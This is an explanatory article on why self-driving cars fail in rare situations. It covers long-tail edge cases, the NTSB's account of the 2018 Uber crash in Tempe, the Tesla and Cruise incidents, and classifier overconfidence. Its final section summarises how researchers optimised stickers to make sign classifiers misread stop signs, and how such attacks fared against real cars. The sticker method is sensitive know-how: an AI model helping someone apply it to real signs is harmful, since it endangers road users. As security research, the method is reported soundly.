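# Rare failures of self-driving cars and what they show about the risk of brittle AI

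## What do "brittleness" and "the long tail" mean for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for all or part of a journey. These cars now handle ordinary traffic well and fail mostly in unusual situations, but a few of those failures have killed people. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Writers on AI risk have since cited such failures as evidence that unreliability can make an AI system dangerous long before it is very capable.

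Engineers call a system brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly when conditions change slightly or in unusual ways. The long tail is the many kinds of events that are each rare but together happen too often to ignore.

### From sensor to brake

A self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street when a man steps off the kerb between two parked vans. The car's cameras record the scene as grids of coloured pixels. Its lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, produces a cloud of points with a distance for each, and its radar also measures distance and speed. None of this data comes with labels. Detection software marks off one cluster of pixels and points as an object with a position and a size. Classification software then assigns it a category, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or traffic cone.

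The category affects the next step, because a pedestrian, unlike a traffic cone, may keep walking. Prediction software estimates where the man will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Motion-planning software then picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of those paths and follow the lanes and traffic law. Here the plan is to stop, and control software converts it into brake pressure. At 40 km/h the car travels about 11 metres per second, and firm braking, which cuts its speed by 5 metres per second every second, stops it in about 12 metres. If a wrong label delays braking by half a second, the car travels about 5.5 metres further before it stops, which is nearly half the braking distance.

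Regulators describe much the same sequence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a "dynamic driving task" that runs from detecting and classifying objects, through planning a manoeuvre, to steering and braking. The task does not include choosing the destination.

Some of these steps run on rules that a programmer wrote, and others on patterns that a machine learned from examples. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes deep neural networks as widespread in automated driving, especially in perception, which covers detection and classification. A deep neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which are tuned on example data by an automatic procedure called training. Instead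 of writing a description of a pedestrian, engineers supply many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and training adjusts the values until the network's output matches the marks. Learned components also do well at prediction and planning, but those steps have traditionally relied more on written rules, such as speed limits, minimum gaps, who goes first at a junction, and the equations that turn a target deceleration into brake pressure. The balance between written rules and learned components differs from company to company.

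End-to-end systems blur the distinction further. In the purest version, a single network takes in sensor data and puts out a path or a steering command, and engineers train the whole chain at once. There may be no separate pedestrian detector to inspect or junction rule to edit. Phil Koopman discusses the trade-off in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay that draws on some 30 years of work on self-driving car safety. He suggests, partly as speculation, that end-to-end learning produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering effort at the start, but that bad behaviour can be hard to remove because someone has to work out which new training data would change it. Hybrids are also possible, such as a learned planner with a handwritten safety check behind it.

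### Who has to watch the road

Two cars that steer and brake in the same way can give the person in the driver's seat quite different duties. SAE International, a global engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both. At both levels, which can together be called "driver assistance", a human must supervise and do the rest of the driving.

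At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged are called an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over after a request, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds to give that person time. A Level 4 system must bring itself to a safe stop without help, but it works only in a limited set of conditions. A Level 5 system has no such limits. A robotaxi with only passengers aboard is a Level 4 vehicle in driverless operation.

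These levels describe the roles that a design assigns, which people do not always follow. Under SAE International's scheme, a driver who ignores the road with Level 1 cruise control on is still the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance, likewise leaves responsibility with the human throughout, and says that only an ADS can let the driver disengage. It also warns that as assistance improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch less closely. Test vehicles such as Uber's combine features of driver assistance and an ADS, because their software is meant to do all the driving but a safety driver sits behind the wheel to take over when it fails.

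The operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 4 system is the limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. For example, a company might confine its cars to a mapped city centre and keep them off the road in snow. If a car leaves its ODD, or if a component failure prevents it from driving reliably, the system should bring it to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 car in a city centre has such a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

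A stop in the middle of the lane can also count as a minimal risk condition. Draft guidance for the first global regulations on automated driving systems lists it as a possible end state, along with the shoulder, a highway exit and the nearest parking spot, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A UN forum adopted the regulations in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A minimal risk condition therefore reduces the risk of a crash but does not eliminate it.

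The fallback also works only if something triggers it. Suppose the software labels the man between the vans as part of a van. Every sensor is working and the street is well inside the ODD, so neither of SAE International's two triggers applies, and the car drives on. Companies also use remote assistance, in which remote staff respond to queries from a driverless car or guide it when the software has low confidence in its output. But Koopman observes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations it handles badly.

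### Brittleness and edge cases

Abrecht and colleagues at the engineering company Bosch use a stop sign to illustrate brittleness in a perception network. The network detects stop signs reliably, but it misses them when the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to disrupt it. The car may then not stop. A human driver would probably still see a stop sign, with a sticker near it.

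Most failures happen without sabotage. In another of their examples, the car meets a sign that requires it to stop but resembles nothing in the training data. The network may well misidentify the sign. If it confuses the sign with a different one that also requires stopping, the car still behaves correctly and the weakness stays hidden. Brittleness is therefore hard to detect from a car's behaviour on any one drive.

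The unfamiliar sign is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the system learned from. Koopman illustrates the idea with two clusters of training data, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, and the software might treat it as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, where the training gives no basis for a response.

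The ODD does not mark the limits of what a network has learned. People write an ODD in terms of weather, road types and traffic, whereas a camera network works on pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that no description in those terms can fully specify the pixel inputs. What is on the road can also change while the written ODD stays the same. When electric scooters arrived on city streets, many detection datasets contained none, so a network trained on them would generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian, even though a rider can travel much faster than someone on foot.

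The everyday term for such situations is "edge case", but people define it differently. The European Commission's regulation defines edge cases as unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines them more loosely as novel or rare situations that need specific design attention, where "rare" still means often enough to trouble a full-scale fleet. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it may be on the street. A heavy parka is an edge case for a system trained only in summer. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

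Nor does any single element have to be new. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign will all be in any respectable training set. Koopman puts them together in two ways:

- The sign stands on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if that is the intention, and then go.
- A road worker is holding the pole, with the sign on top. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round from "stop" to "slow".

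The two cases involve the same objects and look nearly the same. They differ in whether the pole is planted in the ground, and there may be other clues, such as a high-visibility vest or nearby roadworks, though the roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A car that treats the worker's sign as a fixed one will stop, wait for a moment and drive into the construction zone. Some researchers call such combinations "corner cases" and reserve "edge case" for a single factor at its extreme, such as very low visibility. The distinction matters little here, and Rahmani and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

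Koopman accepts that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it had met an edge case, so the term is little use for predicting mistakes. His definition also fits badly where the fault lies in a handwritten rule, since a programmer can get a common situation wrong. It is still the better definition for learned components, because a person's sense of what is unusual is a poor guide to what a dataset left out. With testing added, the working definition of an edge case is a situation missing from, or under-represented in, the data and tests behind a system.

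### The long tail in numbers

A hypothetical example shows why edge cases are more than a list of problems to fix. Two robotaxi companies both have cars that run into trouble once every 10,000 miles on average.

At the first company, ten kinds of situation cause all the failures, and each occurs once every 100,000 miles. Engineers soon see all ten. Each fix removes a tenth of the original failures, so ten fixes remove them all.

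At the second company, the trouble comes from 10,000 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Together they still cause trouble once every 10,000 miles, but fixing ten of them leaves 9,990 and lowers the rate by only 0.1 percent. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year will meet about five of these situations in that time and will almost never meet the same one twice. This pattern is called a long tail, or a heavy tail. Because each kind of situation is so rare, the failures are also hard to find by test driving.

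Real traffic produces some common faults and a great many rare ones, and companies naturally deal with the common ones first. The remaining faults then look more and more like the second company's. How rare an event is doesn't show how much harm it could do. A tail event may be a man in a chicken costume or a child lying in the road. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots in reverse. A sample of a million tickets will probably not include the grand prize, even though that prize is the most important fact about the lottery.

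Koopman doubts that companies will solve this by collecting more data. He thinks they have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds, rightly, that safety requires catching only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, and human drivers also meet situations that are new to them.

How much the remaining failures matter depends on what people entrust to a system that is nearly always right. Frequent mistakes can limit the harm an AI system does, because they make it less capable and discourage people from giving it important work. A car that missed every tenth pedestrian, for example, would never leave the test track. But a car that misses one in several million gets a licence and passengers, and pedestrians step out in front of it expecting it to stop, so its unreliability can be hazardous.

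## What happened in the Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver had been looking down, away from the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. The NTSB does not assign legal blame.

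Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a roof lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and an experimental automated driving system. Uber let the system drive in Tempe only on mapped roads, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night and in most weather. Conditions that evening were well within these limits. The road was dry, five of the six nearby street lights were working, and the system logged no sensor fault. It had been driving for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop.

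Herzberg was walking from the median towards the far kerb, left to right as seen from the car. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) further up the road.

### The last six seconds

Uber gave investigators the car's recorded data, which they used to reconstruct the car's approach at intervals of a fraction of a second. The software gave Herzberg and her bicycle the labels below.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Event |
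|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label holds |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | History lost at each switch |
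| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppression ends, alarm sounds |
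| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed from 44 mph for a right turn at the next junction on its route, not in response to her.

### How the software lost track of her

The software detected Herzberg early and kept tracking her until the impact. But it wrongly predicted where she was going, an error that began with how it classified her.

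Once the software had labelled an object, it assigned the object a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its previously recorded positions) to produce several possible paths. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as standing still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

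Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history. Herzberg's label changed many times in about four seconds. A continuous record of her positions would have shown her moving steadily from left to right across the road, but the software had only a series of short records, each too brief to show much movement. For each record, it assigned her either no goal or the goal of driving along the left lane. None of the resulting predictions put her in front of the car until she was almost there.

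The correct label might not have been enough either. The software did not assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed speed and direction to predict a crossing, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian.

It is less clear why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. One passage in the NTSB report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. But elsewhere the same report describes software that could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, as does the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind it. If that description is right, the missing crosswalk helps explain the bad predictions but not the bad labels. The bicycle at her side may have caused the misclassification, though neither document establishes this.

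### Why the car did not brake hard

With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally predicted a collision. Its response then followed a set of rules that Uber had designed for emergencies.

Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², so the car could slow by at most 7 metres per second each second. It had also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a crash would take more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second it held back its planned braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that action suppression had begun.

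If the hazard was still there when the second was up, the software calculated whether braking within the limits would prevent the crash. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. In Herzberg's case the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and it is unclear whether the gentle slowdown had started when the operator grabbed the wheel.

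With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², but it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had started braking at once, it would have slowed by only about 3.6 metres per second (8 mph) and hit her at around 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have changed little unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit.

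The car could have stopped within the same limits if the software had predicted Herzberg's path earlier. From 44 mph, a car that obeys both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, again by arithmetic. The car was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when radar first detected her. It was a little under 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software took her for a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the next lane. With a correct prediction at that moment, the car could have stopped in time without emergency braking.

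Uber suppressed braking because experimental software raises false alarms, and braking violently for no reason is also dangerous. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not link these crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might make technical sense in a system under development. But it objected to combining the delay with not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, because this left the operator as almost the only protection in an emergency. The system gave the operator no audible warning until it was too late.

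### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision-avoidance system, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a human drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the Volvo's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one of two conflicting commands.

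Volvo later simulated how its automatic braking would have handled the crash. Its engineers varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 simulations and assumed that the driver did nothing. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

In the simulation, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised an emergency. Much of the difference in outcome came from what the two systems did next. In the 17 successful runs, the Volvo slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its path, so it did not have to stop completely. Uber's rule against braking hard when a crash seemed unavoidable reduced her chance of getting clear.

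The simulation isn't conclusive. Volvo ran it on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system's stated limit for avoiding pedestrian collisions or reducing their severity was 43 mph, roughly the speed of Uber's car. But an independent test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. Thatcham restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, and noted that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's.

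### The operator and the company

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face, and investigators timed her glances. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

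She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber had fitted for logging events. The tablet recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

Darkness does little to explain the crash. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the car's video shows, in which Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car spotted a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test shows that she was visible, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so other drivers might not have noticed her so early. The NTSB allowed for the bend in the road before the crash site and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding in time.

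Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the second person's job as identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs, helping to navigate and communicating with the base. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, because a new tablet made logging easier and the change let the company run more cars. This removed a colleague who could also watch the road and who would have seen the driver's phone.

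Uber banned operators from using phones, and posters beside their lounge in Tempe repeated the rule. But supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras inside the cars, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these checks, they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

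The division had more than 1,000 employees and a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for operational safety. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as the safety manager.

### The official causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her visually throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors on Uber's side:

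- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", which is the tendency to watch a system less closely as it seems to work

It attributed all of these to the division's inadequate safety culture. It also cited as factors that Herzberg crossed the road outside a crosswalk while impaired and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing. Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. Arizona did not require Uber to submit any application or safety plan for tests with an operator on board.

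The statement does not list the software's errors as a separate cause. They appear in the detailed findings, where the NTSB faults Uber for failing to manage the risk posed by the system's known limitations. The reasoning is that anyone who tests experimental software should expect it to fail, so the danger to the public depends on the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it would not work for a car without a safety driver, because no one in it would be responsible for catching the same errors.

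### Was it an edge case?

People often describe the crash as an AI failing on an edge case. That description leaves out most of what went wrong.

Pedestrians commonly cross away from crosswalks. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and the company's training course had them practise for this with motorised dummies. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the agency's report, noting that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 percent in the dark.

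The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road, which had no sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably inflated the number. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which works out to some 560,000 miles. Pedestrians could be fairly common on the road without a crash in all those trips, because a crash required a pedestrian in the car's path at the wrong moment, a series of bad predictions and an inattentive operator.

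The label might fit in a narrower sense. People walking bicycles across several lanes at night may have been rare in Uber's training data, even if jaywalkers in general were not. The NTSB did not report what the data contained, so this is a guess. It would also explain only why the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

Classification is hard for any automated driving system, and designers have to assume that it will sometimes go wrong, so changing labels should not have been enough to kill someone. A more robust design would have kept a record of where an object had been even when its label changed, and treated an object it couldn't confidently identify as a reason to slow down if that object was moving towards the car's lane. But the less certain Uber's software was about what Herzberg was, the less it retained about her movement. This is brittleness in the sense used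 here, since a modest error in one component led to a complete failure in the next. Much of that brittleness came from how people had designed the system to handle uncertainty, and more training images of pedestrians with bicycles would not by themselves have corrected it.

Uber's own rerun of the crash gives limited support to the same conclusion. Uber fed the sensor data from that night into a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the newer version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. By then Uber had changed several things at once, including path prediction and the emergency rules, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better perception and how much from better design. Uber also ran the test without an independent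 check.

The operator's inattention was the most direct failure, and the evidence for it is strong. She broke a clear rule, and an attentive person would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But Uber relied too heavily on her attention. It had removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and kept its own system from giving a prompt warning, and it rarely checked whether the remaining operator was watching. Each decision had a practical reason, such as radar interference, false alarms or the wish to run more cars, but nobody at the company had the main job of assessing their combined risk. The safety culture therefore deserves more weight than any single event in the timeline, including the perception error that people remember.

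### Aftermath

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

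Uber changed the software to address each fault. The system now kept an object's history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. At the new limit, braking takes 0.35 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force, instead of 1.4. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking commands should take priority, so that the factory system could stay on. Resolving the conflict that had justified switching it off took about nine months. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, where there is less need for hard braking.

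The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from developers before they test on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. They were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts review it. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so its letters that December could only request a reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

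Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, under a deal agreed in December 2020.

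## Why do learned driving systems fail in rare situations?

Many of the errors in Tempe came from hand-written rules, such as the one that discarded Herzberg's tracking history whenever the system reclassified her. Learned components have their own weaknesses, which arise in training.

Training adjusts a network to lower its average error over a set of examples. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard methods give every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers multiply how often an event happens by how much harm it does. Suppose a network that predicts where other road users will go is off by 1 metre on 99 percent of its training examples and by 5 metres on the other 1 percent, which show abrupt swerves. The average error is 1.04 metres. Halving the error on the swerves lowers that average by 2.5 centimetres, while cutting the error on ordinary driving by 3 percent lowers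 it by about 3 centimetres. Training therefore slightly favours the second improvement, though the first probably matters far more for safety.

Developers can try to reduce these failures by giving rare or dangerous examples more weight. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this for movement prediction in *SAIL*. They identified difficult examples by three measures: how badly a basic model predicts them, how close they come to a collision, and how complicated the movement is. They needed all three because a movement can be rare but easy to predict, or common but dangerous. On the hardest 1 percent of examples, their method cut prediction error by up to 28.8 percent compared with the best earlier methods. But extra weight helps only with rare events that are already in the dataset.

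### Unfamiliar appearance

Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, probably because its training data included too few of them. A network learns whatever pixel patterns separate the pedestrians in its training images from everything else, even if those patterns depend on something irrelevant, such as the colour of a coat. If hardly any of those pedestrians wear yellow but many signs and machines are yellow, the network can learn to treat the colour as evidence that something isn't a person. A gap like this endangers road workers, who wear yellow so that drivers will see them.

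An object's surroundings can also mislead a network. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) took a photograph of a car and used an image generator to paint new surroundings, such as fog, snow, glare or darkness. They left the car's pixels unchanged and steered the generator towards scenes that confused an object detector. In 6.58 percent of the resulting images, the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or reported things that were not there, in one case an aeroplane. The failures persisted when the researchers recoloured the car red or blue.

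That percentage can't be used to estimate failure rates on real roads. The researchers were searching for failures, they tested a detector on its own, not as part of a complete driving system, and the figure corresponds to only 5 of the 76 car images they analysed. The experiment does show that a detector's output for a car can depend on the scenery behind it.

### A truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S, which drove under the trailer, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Brown was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that controlled the car's speed and kept it in its lane. The car neither braked nor warned him. It was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) at impact, according to the NTSB's 2017 report on the crash (HAR-17/02).

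The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. At the time, carmakers built automatic braking mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. Mobileye, which supplied the camera's image-recognition technology, said after the crash that its products would not detect vehicles turning across a car's path until 2018.

The car also had radar, which does not depend on recognising what a truck looks like. But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the software ignored radar echoes that resembled those from an overhead road sign, so that the car would not brake for signs. A high trailer seen from the side can produce a similar echo. The software also relied on the camera to confirm what the radar had detected. In September 2016, Tesla announced an update that would let the radar trigger braking without that confirmation.

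In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing trailer, in Delray Beach, Florida, and killed its driver, Jeremy Banner. Trucks often cross highways of this kind, which have junctions without traffic lights, so the situation was unusual only relative to what the engineers had designed for. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for controlled-access highways, where traffic does not cross, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's overreliance on the automation. It named Tesla's design, which permitted that overreliance, as a contributing factor.

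### Misreading a collision

A car can also respond tolerably to the first moments of an emergency and then misinterpret what has happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

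Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent and a wider review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and published both in January 2024. According to Exponent, the software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view until the final stop, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

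Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is the right response to a minor scrape because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Pulling over did harm here because it relied on the same inaccurate model of the scene that had caused the wrong classification. A more cautious rule would have kept the car still after any collision until the software or a person had established where the pedestrian was.

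Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how the software responded to collisions. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had failed to tell officials plainly about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

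### Confident mistakes

The overconfidence Koopman observes can keep a car from slowing down or asking for help. It comes partly from how classifiers calculate confidence.

A classifier gives each category it knows a score, and then usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the score for category *i* is *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

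where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose an object scores 6 as a vehicle, 2 as a pedestrian and 1 as a cyclist. The formula gives "vehicle" a probability of 97.6 percent. The probabilities always add up to 100 percent, so if the object is actually a fallen mattress, the three categories still divide the whole total among themselves. The formula compares the categories only with one another. It doesn't measure how much the object resembles anything in the training data.

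Strange inputs can even raise a network's confidence. If all three scores double, confidence in "vehicle" rises to 99.96 percent, although the evidence may be no better. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, confidence in some category approaches 100 percent as an input moves ever further from the training data in almost any direction. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a real image can be from the training data, but high confidence does not require extreme distances. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading image classifier assigned to familiar categories with more than 99 percent confidence.

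Object detectors usually have an extra category for background, but this does not solve the problem of unfamiliar objects. The examples of background also come from the training data, and a detector may classify an unfamiliar object as background and report nothing. Abrecht and colleagues suggest monitoring for unfamiliar data while the car is driving. Such a monitor has to work without examples of everything it should catch, and if it is too sensitive, the car will keep stopping for unusual but harmless things.

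### Stickers on stop signs

Researchers can also search for inputs that a network gets wrong. In the best-known driving example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017).

They calculated the pattern with an optimisation procedure that balanced three aims: changing as little of the sign as possible, using colours that a printer could reproduce, and pushing the classifier towards the wrong label on average across many views of the sign. The views varied in distance, angle and lighting, because a pattern that works from only one position is little use against a moving car. They also confined the changes to patches that resembled graffiti, which most people would ignore.

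The classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers intended in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8 percent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. For a second classifier, the rates were 80 and 87.5 percent. But the researchers had built both classifiers and used full knowledge of how they worked. Each classifier received a cropped image of the sign, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene. No car acted on the classifiers' answers.

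Tests on commercial cars have given mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one production system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether three published attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, could hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four popular car models. They could not inspect the carmakers' software, so they designed the stickers using publicly available networks and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

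The attacks on traffic signs had no effect in any of three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. In the other two combinations, the attacks worked every time, both against the stop-sign detection of the same car model. The success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original papers tested attacks on unfamiliar networks.

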